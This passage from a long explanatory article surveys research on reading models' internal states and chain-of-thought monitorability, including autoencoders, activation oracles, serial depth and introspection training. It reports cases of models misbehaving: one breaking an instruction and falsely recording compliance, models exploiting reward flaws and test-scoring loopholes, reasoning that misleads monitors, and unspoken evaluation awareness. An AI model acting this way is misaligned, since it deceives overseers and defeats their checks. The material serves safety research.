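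Descriptions from the Claude versions are about 500 tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that condensing them to two or three sentences substantially lowered the variance recovered. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered it only slightly, so the variance recovered doesn't depend much on exact wording.

Copying the input can take far fewer bits than describing the activation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that saw only the last 12 tokens of the original text. It recovered 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for a version of the full method that read activations from 12 positions. Twelve tokens of prose carry about 44 bits, but the reconstructor contains a copy of the target's lower layers and can use the tokens to redo much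 of the computation. Most of the variance in these activations therefore reflects recent input text.

These figures are all for one vector at one layer. Describing that layer at every position of a 1,000-token prompt would take 150,000 tokens, at 150 tokens per description.

### Why variance recovered is not meaning recovered

A fact can matter a great deal to a reader but account for very little variance, just as the last digit of a random number accounts for little of that number's variance. The score also depends on how varied the texts are. Over a varied collection of web pages, a reconstruction that captures only the topic and the last few words will easily beat the average vector. But when researchers varied the price of a can of soup in one math problem, reconstructions by three released autoencoders were less accurate than the average over the variants. An autoencoder can therefore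 recover most of the variance between web pages and still miss the number that determines an answer.

Lek and colleagues identify a further problem, which would remain even if the reconstructor were perfect. For vectors of length 1, the lowest possible average squared error after reading a description is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that the description could refer to. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, which is 1 bit of information. But left and right average to zero, and so do all four directions together, so the error is 2 with or without the description. Training would give the verbalizer no reward for supplying that bit.

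Bazzani and Mossing tested how useful the descriptions were by checking whether they revealed when a book was written and whether they mentioned a plausible method for a math problem the model was about to answer. Scores on both tests rose during the first 100 training steps and then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that longer training replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful to the reconstructor.

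### What the descriptions revealed in audits

Anthropic used the method to look for signs that its models recognized safety tests without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described activations at 50 random tokens in each response from Claude Opus 4.6 and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they flagged 16% of responses in a test of destructive coding, in which the model never mentioned being tested. They also flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% of ordinary conversations.

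No one can check these rates against what the model really represented, but they moved in the expected direction. Pushing the activations toward evaluation awareness raised the rates, pushing them away lowered them, and rewriting prompts to look more realistic tended to lower them too. The rates depend on how many tokens the researchers sample, so they are not calibrated probabilities. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model expressed evaluation awareness in more responses than the method flagged.

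In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a variable stating that it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's output never mentioned. The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the team to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

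Editing a description can show whether its content affects the target model. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations mentioned "rabbit" as a coming rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit theme to a mouse theme, reconstructed vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The new rhyme appeared about half the time. This supports the description's claim that the model was planning a rhyme, but not its other content, such as a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text.

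Anthropic also ran an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. An AI auditor without access to the training data uncovered this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder, and in less than 3% without it, even when given other interpretability tools.

### Informative descriptions made of false claims

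Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims were more reliable than specific ones. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 24% of claims about details. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

Lek and colleagues checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. They found that 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet a judge that saw only the descriptions picked the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. By Fano's inequality, its choices carried at least 3.0 of a possible 3.3 bits about which candidate was real. In one source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of a man whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed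 that the passage was giving someone's real name, but the names in the description were invented.

The measure of unsupported claims is too strict, because it counts anything absent from the source, even a correct report that the model was planning to write "rabbit". But an invented surname is hard to explain as something the model was representing and had not written.

These errors can survive training because reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can do this while misstating what the activation does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves a general version. For example, if the verbalizer consistently swaps "rewarded" with "penalized" and the reconstructor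 swaps them back, a human reader learns the opposite of the truth. Even a perfect reconstruction score can't rule out such a swap, because the reconstructions are the same with or without it.

Denamganaï also cites an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that changed only the warm start. The researchers asked Claude for false descriptions instead of its best guesses, then trained as usual. The resulting autoencoder recovered 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal one, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible. The judge found 7.6% of the normal autoencoder's claims plausible, down from 21% at the start of reinforcement learning.

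Training did remove some errors. When the researchers had Claude end every description with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. The false descriptions, by contrast, varied with the text and usually quoted its last word correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each description, which was about the last word, recovered 67% of the variance. A small amount of accurate text may therefore have accounted for most of the score.

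Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative, one at a time, and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Only about 2% of the replacements made a clear difference. This is a lower bound on the share of claims the reconstruction depended on, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when he masked the content words, which suggests that the score came from the overall topic.

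### Asking questions about an activation

Activation oracles are language models fine-tuned to receive another model's activations and answer questions about them, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the standard training recipe, which uses conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and practice at predicting the text before or after an activation. The recipe does not train oracles to reconstruct activations.

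A specific question saves bits because the answer can be short, but it also gives the oracle something to guess from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%. One oracle's explanation of a response about electronic locks was an invented story about memorable brand names.

An oracle can also reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from that. Its answer then reveals nothing about what the target did with the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in two earlier methods, one of which trains a model to answer questions about activations. On six kinds of factual question, the trained method averaged 64% accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B's activations, and the same model given only the text did equally well. Good results on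 these questions therefore can't show that a method reads anything beyond the input.

Li and colleagues then taught a target model facts about imaginary people that the describing model had never learned. When the facts involved invented things, such as made-up foods, neither method answered any questions correctly. When the facts paired the people with real foods, sports and countries at random, the trained method was right at most 8% of the time. In the reverse experiment, they taught the facts only to the describing model, which produced them in 12% to 45% of its answers. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses account for some of those answers.

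The first result may partly reflect what was in the activations. In a related test, a probe trained to read such facts reached only 18% to 38%. The reverse experiment is harder to dismiss because the describing model was presenting its own knowledge as the target's.

In the auditing game, the autoencoder began as a copy of the misaligned model, so the verbalizer had already learned about the flaws that the model was exploiting. Some descriptions may have drawn on that knowledge instead of the activation. If so, the auditor still found the right motive, but those descriptions are weak evidence that the model was acting on it at that moment.

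Asking the target model directly sometimes works as well as using a second model. *Activation Oracles* (2025), the paper that introduced the name, includes an informal check on a description of a film in which three of fourteen details were wrong. The oracle flagged three statements and was right about two. Asking the target model follow-up questions worked about as well.

### Silent reasoning about math problems

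In July 2026, researchers tested whether descriptions reveal reasoning that a model never writes down. They gave three open models about 900 competition math problems and required an immediate answer. They then used the released autoencoders to describe the activation at the last position before the answer.

On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B each got 45 right. For each model, only 16% of the descriptions before correct answers resembled a chain of reasoning. Before the 78 wrong answers, one of Gemma's descriptions resembled one, and none of Llama's did. In one of the best examples, the problem asked for the slope of a line between two points, and the description contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2.

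Even that example might not be a record of the computation, because a verbalizer that can infer the problem and the answer could fill in the textbook method, as Claude did when it explained its addition. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem statement alone. The best of ten invented descriptions led to reconstructions as accurate as the real description did, though a single invented one usually did worse. Similarly, an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B that could read activations from the problem text wrote convincing solutions about as often when the model's answer was badly wrong as when it wasn't.

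Small models may do little silent reasoning on such problems, leaving little to describe. The method might therefore still work on a stronger model, but the test shows that a sensible-looking solution is not enough to establish success.

### How far this raises the limit

Descriptions of a model's activations can make information available that the model doesn't state unprompted. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify writers' age groups, their native languages and the period in which books were written. For almost all of the 32 wordings tested, it did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the original text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when given only the text, so the text contained the answers. The descriptions put some of that information into a form that the smaller model could use.

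Translating activations into text can also reveal information that a transcript lacks. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from each altered model's and translated the difference into text, which recovered the word for most of the models.

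A description can't contain more information about the state than the single vector the verbalizer reads, and it often contains much less. Denamganaï tested whether a model could use descriptions to rank a true account of a conversation above close but false alternatives. A score of 0% meant no improvement over using unrelated evidence, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. The descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, while the transcript scored 92% to 100%. An activation oracle's answers to one general request did little better than the descriptions, at 19%.

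In another test, Denamganaï asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. The verbalizer's length limit was a few hundred words lower than a Claude version's, but one sentence would have been enough to mention the hint. A second model can therefore omit the same kind of one-bit fact that a self-report omits.

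Directly rewarding accuracy helps with claims that someone can check. Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Using it for only a short phase at the end made the claims substantially more accurate with little added vagueness. However, the judge could not check claims about the model's inner state, which are the ones an auditor would need the description for, so it ignored them.

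## How written reasoning changes what the words can carry

Unlike an autoencoder's description of an activation, a chain of thought can be part of the computation it describes, because a model takes every token it writes back in as input. If a calculation needs an intermediate result and the model can pass it on only through the text, the text has to contain that result.

### Two routes from earlier computation to later words

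Earlier computation affects later words through attention and through the text. Attention can carry information that was never written as a token, but each head reads only the output of the layer just below its own. A result from the top layers can therefore get back to the bottom layers only as a sampled token.

Suppose a model must do a ten-step calculation in which every step needs the previous result, and each of its four layers can do one step. The prompt ends at position 5.

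| Position | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Last token of the prompt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Result of step 4 |
| 6 | Result of step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | Step 8 | Result of step 8 |
| 7 | Result of step 8 | Step 9 | Step 10 | | | Final answer |

If the model wrote "so" at position 5 instead of the result of step 4, it couldn't use attention to finish the calculation. The top layer at position 6 could read the result of step 3 and repeat step 4, but there would be no layer above it to do step 5. Extra positions wouldn't help, because attention passes information only to later positions and higher layers.

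A model doesn't need written reasoning for work it can do in parallel. Adding 16 numbers one after another takes 15 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes only four rounds. The need for written reasoning depends on the longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before, which may be much shorter than the working a person would write out. Claude 3.5 Haiku's parallel routes for adding 36 and 59 fit easily into one pass through the network, so it didn't need to write out its method.

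In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of basic operations that a model can perform between one readable point, such as a token, and the next. Each operation takes at most two numbers, so a sum of n numbers adds log₂ n to the depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper limits of 4,490 for the smallest version and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the larger figure. The true depths may be lower, because a more efficient arrangement of the same computation might need fewer steps.

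The depth argument shows that long serial reasoning has to pass through tokens, but not that a reader can understand those tokens or that every sentence in a chain of thought contributes to the reasoning. Some evidence suggests that written steps can replace work otherwise done in the activations, since deleting J-space content hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on math problems much less when it could write out its reasoning.

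### How much attention can carry

Models may also need to write things down because attention carries less information than the size of its vectors suggests. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues study this in *Lost in Transmission* (2025), using a simplified model of a transformer. They cut the input in two at an arbitrary point and ask how much information has to cross the cut. Computation on either side is unlimited, but only a limited number of summary bits and individually chosen tokens can cross. A problem counts as easy if some fixed number of each is enough for inputs of any length.

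In the INDEX problem, Alice had to send n bits because she didn't know which one Bob would need. The problem becomes easy with attention, because the model can fetch the right bit after the question arrives, so one token is enough. Deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros is hard by this definition, because the part before the cut has to send a running count. The count needs about log₂ n bits, which is only 8 bits for a string of 200 digits.

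Schnabel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models without reasoning. Most did well on the easy problems at every length, but on the hard ones none beat random guessing at length 200. With hotel reviews, too, finding the one negative review was much easier than judging whether most were positive. Counting ones takes very little depth, and 8 bits is a tiny fraction of what a vector nominally holds, so neither depth nor vector capacity explains the failure. Schnabel and colleagues conjecture that the effective bandwidth of attention is small, though they don't know why. The models might also never have learned to keep an exact count, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

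In theory, written steps remove the difficulty. Schnabel and colleagues prove that with a chain of thought, 2 bits and 3 tokens crossing the cut are enough for any problem a computer can solve. In the proof, the model writes out the complete memory of a very simple computer after each operation, so each new operation needs only the computer's current state and one symbol. This can take an impractical number of tokens. In the experiments, reasoning limited to about 250 words helped modestly, while OpenAI's o3, which had no such limit, did extremely well and sometimes used more than 10,000 tokens.

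### What a reader can gain from the reasoning

Suppose someone wants to know whether a program written by a model cheats on its tests. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculate how much the chain of thought can help. They write X for the prompt, O for the output and Y for the fact about the output that the reader wants to know. Their Z is the chain of thought, not the part of the internal state that a model can put into words. If δ is the accuracy that an ideal reader gains by seeing Z as well as X, then

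0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

I(Y;Z|X) is the information the reasoning adds about Y for someone who already has the prompt. It must be in nats for the formula. Nats use natural logarithms, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

An ideal reader picks the most probable value of Y and is right with that probability. Reading the reasoning shifts the probabilities of the possible values, and the reader's accuracy can't rise by more than the total size of those shifts. Pinsker's inequality limits that total to √(2K), where K measures in nats how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The average of K is I(Y;Z|X), which gives the bound.

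For example, suppose half of a model's programs cheat and the prompt gives no clue which, so a reader without the reasoning is right 50% of the time. If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats (about 0.029 bits) of information about whether a program cheats, it can raise the reader's accuracy by at most √0.04 = 0.2, to 70%.

The bound is twice as large as it needs to be. Probabilities add up to one, so when some rise, others fall by the same total, and accuracy can rise by at most half the sum of the shifts. The increase is therefore at most √(I(Y;Z|X)/2), which caps accuracy in the example at 60%. Fano's inequality gives the same figure. Above 0.5 nats, the published bound is greater than 1, so it doesn't limit accuracy at all.

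Reasoning can also share a lot of information with the output without revealing what the reader wants to know. If Y depends only on the output and the prompt, the shared information splits into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

A chain of thought that lists the program's variable names but never mentions the tests gives the reader a good deal of information about the output. However, all of that information may be in the last term, which doesn't help the reader detect cheating. So shared information between reasoning and output is necessary but not sufficient for a gain in accuracy. A task that forces a model to reason in writing guarantees only that the reasoning and the output share some information.

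Real readers do worse than the ideal one, and Anwar and colleagues divide the shortfall into two errors. The information gap is the reader's failure to work out from the reasoning what the model will output, for example because the reader can't follow the model's shorthand. Elicitation error is the failure to judge that output correctly, as when a reader predicts the exact program the model will write but doesn't recognize it as cheating. Using the model itself as the reader removes the information gap, because it already has the right probabilities for its own outputs. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models.

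They say it is unclear whether their analysis covers facts about the model or its computation, such as whether the model recognized a test. The accuracy bound covers these facts, since its proof works for any Y. The split of the shared information doesn't, because it assumes that Y depends only on the output and the prompt. A chain of thought could therefore reveal that a model recognized a test even if recognizing it didn't change the answer.

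### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Anwar and colleagues also trained models to increase I(O;Z|X). For each prompt, a model wrote 16 chains of thought, each with an answer. The reward for an answer compared its probability after its own reasoning with its average probability after all 16:

log P(answer | own reasoning, prompt) − log (average of P(answer | each reasoning, prompt))

An answer that is equally likely after any of the chains earns nothing. The reward doesn't need anyone to label which answers cheat.

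They tested it on three tasks with deliberate flaws in the scoring. Programs had to pass only two visible tests, any negative number counted as a correct answer to a math problem, and translations of theorems into the formal language Lean only had to compile. Another language model, the monitor, read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the answer exploited the flaw. In some runs, the model in training also received a reward when the monitor judged its answer genuine. The results below are for 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

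| Task | Reward | Monitor accuracy | Answers exploiting the flaw | Truly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task score | 92.5% | 95.7% | 3.3% |
| Coding | Task score and monitor's approval | 28.5% | 72.0% | 25.4% |
| Coding | Both, plus shared information | 88.9% | 11.9% | 71.2% |
| Math | Task score | 31.9% | 99.1% | 0.6% |
| Math | Task score and monitor's approval | 6.4% | 96.9% | 1.4% |
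| Math | Both, plus shared information | 94.3% | 1.3% | 19.0% |
| Lean | Task score | 16.0% | 85.1% | 13.6% |
| Lean | Task score and monitor's approval | 0.8% | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| Lean | Both, plus shared information | 51.2% | 25.8% | 23.3% |

Training can produce reasoning that misleads an outside reader. On the math and Lean tasks, this happened even without a reward for the monitor's approval. Adding the shared-information reward greatly reduced exploitation on all three tasks, and repeating the Lean task with Gemma-4-12B gave similar results.

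The monitor's accuracy is harder to interpret, because it depends on how common exploitation is. In the last math run, labeling every answer "genuine" would have been right 98.7% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the real monitor. These accuracies therefore don't measure δ, the gain from reading the reasoning. Better evidence comes from a separate model that scored, from 0 to 4, how completely the reasoning accounted for the answer. Adding the shared-information reward raised this score from 1.7 to 2.6 for coding and from 1.0 to 2.5 for Lean, but hardly changed it for math.

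A model could also earn this reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. After training on the Lean task, 53% of chains of thought contained the complete final answer, compared with none after training on the true score. When the researchers deleted the copied passages, the monitor's accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on every task, so copying doesn't explain that accuracy. But a model that knows about the reward may copy more. When the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B that the grader favored reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of chains stating the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. They judged that only about 1% of responses were deliberate attempts to game the reward.

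### Answers that come before the reasoning ends

If the prompt already determines a model's answer, I(O;Z|X) is zero and the reasoning can't help an ideal reader predict the answer more accurately. An ordinary reader who can't predict the answer from the prompt may still learn something from the reasoning, but the model didn't need to write it.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at successive points in their reasoning: using a probe on the activations, making the model answer immediately, and having another model read the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from early on, while the model reading the text often couldn't yet predict the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions,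 all three methods started near chance and improved together, though they matched more closely for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

Models can also choose actions early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a linear probe could predict whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it wrote any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning then often justified the new choice. These results are stronger evidence of an early choice than the probe's accuracy alone, because they show that the early state can influence both the action and the explanation.

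Other decisions form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that chose between acting and abstaining. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe did no better than a baseline that used only the text, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.68. At the end, the probe reached 0.976.

A probe that seems to detect the final answer may also be detecting only the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several named candidates and looked at the token just before the reasoning first mentioned a wrong one. A probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time, but a probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. On MMLU questions, however, Qwen3-8B's activations revealed the final answer more clearly than the next candidate. Han and colleagues changed the model,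 the task and the type of probe together, so they can't tell what reversed the result.

The forced answers in *Reasoning Theater* largely avoid this objection, because the model actually gives its answer when the researchers cut off its reasoning. It might work out the answer only at that moment, but it still doesn't need the rest of the text. The evidence fits the depth argument, since the model may be able to answer a question that mostly requires recall in one pass through the network. For such questions, the chain of thought can leave out the real basis of an answer without making the answer worse.

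### Feeding vectors back instead of tokens

The depth argument fails if a model can send a vector from its top layer back to the bottom. Researchers at Meta tried this in 2024 with a method called Coconut. As *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains, Coconut takes the final vector at a reasoning position and uses it as the input at the next position, where a token's vector would normally go. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the step as

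e_{t+1} = g(h_t)

where h_t is the final vector at position t, e_{t+1} is the next input, and g either leaves the vector unchanged or applies a learned transformation. After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to writing words.

In the four-layer example, the result of step 4 would enter position 6 as a vector, and the model could finish all ten steps without writing any of them down. Unlike a token, the vector can in principle also represent several possible next steps at once.

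In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) calculate that each vector step adds the depth of another full pass through the network. Their approximate formula gives a depth of about 5,500 for a standard transformer with 64 layers, 5,120 numbers per vector and a text of 131,072 tokens. A thousand vector steps would raise that to about 5.5 million. By their count, no open model that reasons in words exceeds a depth of 17,000.

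Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned its meaning from human text and still handles it as text, even if later training has made the reasoning hard to follow. Developers can therefore calculate the depth before training a model, but a low depth doesn't guarantee legible reasoning.

Vector feedback is difficult to train because it makes each position depend on the previous one's final vector. The model then has to process the positions of a training text in order, whereas a standard transformer processes them all at once. Several designs from 2026 use approximations to avoid this. For example, *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (2026) updates interleaved groups of positions in turn, processing the positions within each group in parallel. The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues feeds back tokens as well as vectors, so it still produces readable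 text, but its reasoning no longer has to go through that text.

Looped transformers add depth in a more limited way, by running the same layers several times before producing a token. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI used this method in part of GPT-6 Astra. Several researchers worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but think greater depth may contribute significantly.

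OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing as they get better at predicting text, so architecture isn't the only factor. The study concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

Some designs are hard to classify. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, writes a block of text by revising all of it in up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can read what passes between rounds. If they can't, the depth is roughly 48 times as large in the worst case. In typical use, the model stops after 12 to 16 rounds, and the depth is about a third of that worst case.

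A model that can reason at length in vectors may not do so. For *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a small model with CODI, a method similar to Coconut, on calculations in which each step used the previous result. With two or three steps, they could read every intermediate result from the vectors. With four or more, they could usually find only the last one or two. The missing results might have been there in a form their tools couldn't read, but the early inputs often had little effect on the answer, so the model could take a shortcut. When they changed the arithmetic so that early inputs always mattered, accuracy fell and they could no longer read the intermediate results.

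Translating the vectors into text recovers some of what a written chain of thought would have shown. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested whether monitors could detect that a model had relied on a hint in the prompt. In math problems, a written chain of thought can reveal this when its steps don't match the answer. On math, monitors trained on translated vectors did as well as monitors of written reasoning, but they did not on question answering, where they also did worse on unfamiliar data.

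## What the limits mean for training models to report honestly

Written reasoning can leave out the real basis of an answer, so a user may still have to ask the model directly. A developer who wants truthful replies must decide which reply to reward when the model can access only part of what the user wants to know.

### The best report from partial information

Let Y be the fact in question, such as what caused an answer, and let Z be the part of the internal state that the model can put into words. The model gives a probability q(y) for each possible value y of Y. A grader then finds out the true value and applies the logarithmic score, a penalty of −log₂ q(Y), which is the surprise of that value. The penalty is 0 if the model gave the true value a probability of 1, and 1 bit if it gave it a probability of 1/2.

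When Z has the value z, each answer y is true with probability P(y|z), so the expected loss is

−Σ P(y|z) log₂ q(y) = H(Y|Z=z) + D

where D = Σ P(y|z) log₂ [P(y|z)/q(y)]. This D, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can't be negative. Its opposite, −D, is the average of log₂ [q(y)/P(y|z)], and the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The average of q(y)/P(y|z) is at most the sum of the q(y), which is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. D equals zero only if q matches P exactly. The best report therefore states P(Y|Z), and its expected loss is H(Y|Z).

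H(Y|Z) is the same as H(Y) − I(Y;Z), so the average loss of any report is

H(Y) − I(Y;Z) + average D

H(Y) depends on the question. I(Y;Z) measures how much information about the answer the model has access to, and D measures how far its report departs from what that information supports. A model scores worse if it lacks information about the answer, which lowers I(Y;Z), or if it lies or is overconfident, which raises D. If the model can't work out P(Y|Z) from Z, its lowest achievable loss is higher.

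Suppose a model picks option C in a multiple-choice test, and there are four equally likely causes: a hint in the prompt, a memory of the same question, a calculation, or elimination of the other options. Z is identical in all four cases. The table compares three reports under two graders. The first grader finds out the cause and applies the logarithmic score. The second can't find out the cause and rewards definite answers by giving a mark equal to the highest percentage that the report assigns to any one cause.

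| Report | Average loss when the grader knows the cause | Mark for definiteness |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for each cause | 2.00 bits | 25 |
| 70% for calculation, 10% for each of the others | 2.62 bits | 70 |
| 97% for calculation, 1% for each of the others | 4.99 bits | 97 |

The graders rank the reports in opposite orders. None of the reports gives any information about the cause, because the model would give the same report in all four cases. But the last would convince most readers of a claim that is false three times out of four. Training with the second grader therefore rewards confabulation.

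Knowing the true cause isn't enough to train honest reporting if the grader penalizes a wrong answer no more than "I can't tell." If a correct cause earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, naming a cause at random earns 0.25 points on average, so the model should always guess. "I can't tell" becomes the better reply only when a wrong answer loses more than a third of a point. If the grader can check only one report in ten and gives every other definite answer a full point, the penalty for a wrong answer it catches must be more than 12 points.

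### What training can and cannot change

Training can lower the loss by reducing D, which means teaching the model to claim only what Z supports. It can also increase I(Y;Z). If the model in the example learned to distinguish the hint and the memory from the other two causes, its lowest possible loss would fall from 2 bits to 1 without making its reply longer.

Training doesn't change the capacity of the reply, which depends on its length and the size of the vocabulary. It also doesn't let a standard transformer send results from its top layers back to its lower ones except through the text. Z can't hold more information about the cause than the whole state does. Training may raise this last limit by changing the state, but the report then describes a somewhat different model.

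### Training that widened access

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* describes training that uses the logarithmic score directly. The researchers injected a vector into one of ten sentences and trained small Llama models to report that sentence's number. They knew the right answer because they had chosen the sentence, and the training loss was the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that answer.

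Training raised the accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters from 9.6%, about the level of guessing, to 60.6%, averaged over injection layers and strengths. By Fano's inequality, its answers then carried at least 1.1 of a possible 3.32 bits. The answer was a single number both before and after training, so the whole gain came from better access. Larger models improved less, from 14.4% to 34.7% with 3 billion parameters and from 16.8% to 28.3% with 8 billion. The smallest model reached only 28.2% when the researchers always injected at layer 3 during training instead of varying the layer.

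The paper also reports that the training carried over to a new task, identifying which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2% when the training also taught it to name the concept, but guessing gives 50%. If the original 30.2% reflected a consistent preference for the weaker injection, a reader could have learned at least 0.12 bits from the untrained model by reversing its answers, while the trained model's average accuracy guarantees only about 0.001 bits. The trained model did reach 100% at its best combination of layer and strengths, so it may have learned something that works only in some conditions.

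*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict a property of the reply they would give to a prompt, such as its second character, without writing the reply. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. After both models were trained on the same records of Llama 3.1 70B's behavior, Llama predicted that behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did. When further training changed a model's behavior, its predictions followed the new behavior.

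A model could make these predictions without looking at any earlier state. As Binder and colleagues point out, it could compute its reply internally and then read off the second character. The models also failed to predict properties that depended on a long output, such as a story, and the training didn't help them with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

Reports on what drives a choice are closer to what a user wants. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 fictional characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. The researchers gave each character random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and left these weights out of the training data. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The correlation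 between the reported weights and those implied by the model's choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Training the models on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

If the weights and reports followed a normal distribution, the information in GPT-4o's reports would have risen from about 0.25 to 0.57 bits per weight. A whole number from −100 to 100 can carry up to 7.65 bits, far more than either figure. Training also improved reports about characters for whom the models had learned no special preferences, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is better evidence of transfer than the injection study provides, though both tasks involve weighing attributes.

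In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the results of experiments on a model as the correct answers. In one task, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, then removed it to see whether Qwen3-8B's answer changed. They trained a copy of the model to predict the outcome, again with the logarithmic score. Before training, the copy predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although about half the hints made a difference. Training raised the share of completely correct predictions from 8.9% to 83.4%. Models often fail to answer yes-or-no questions like this one truthfully, and here training largely corrected the failure.

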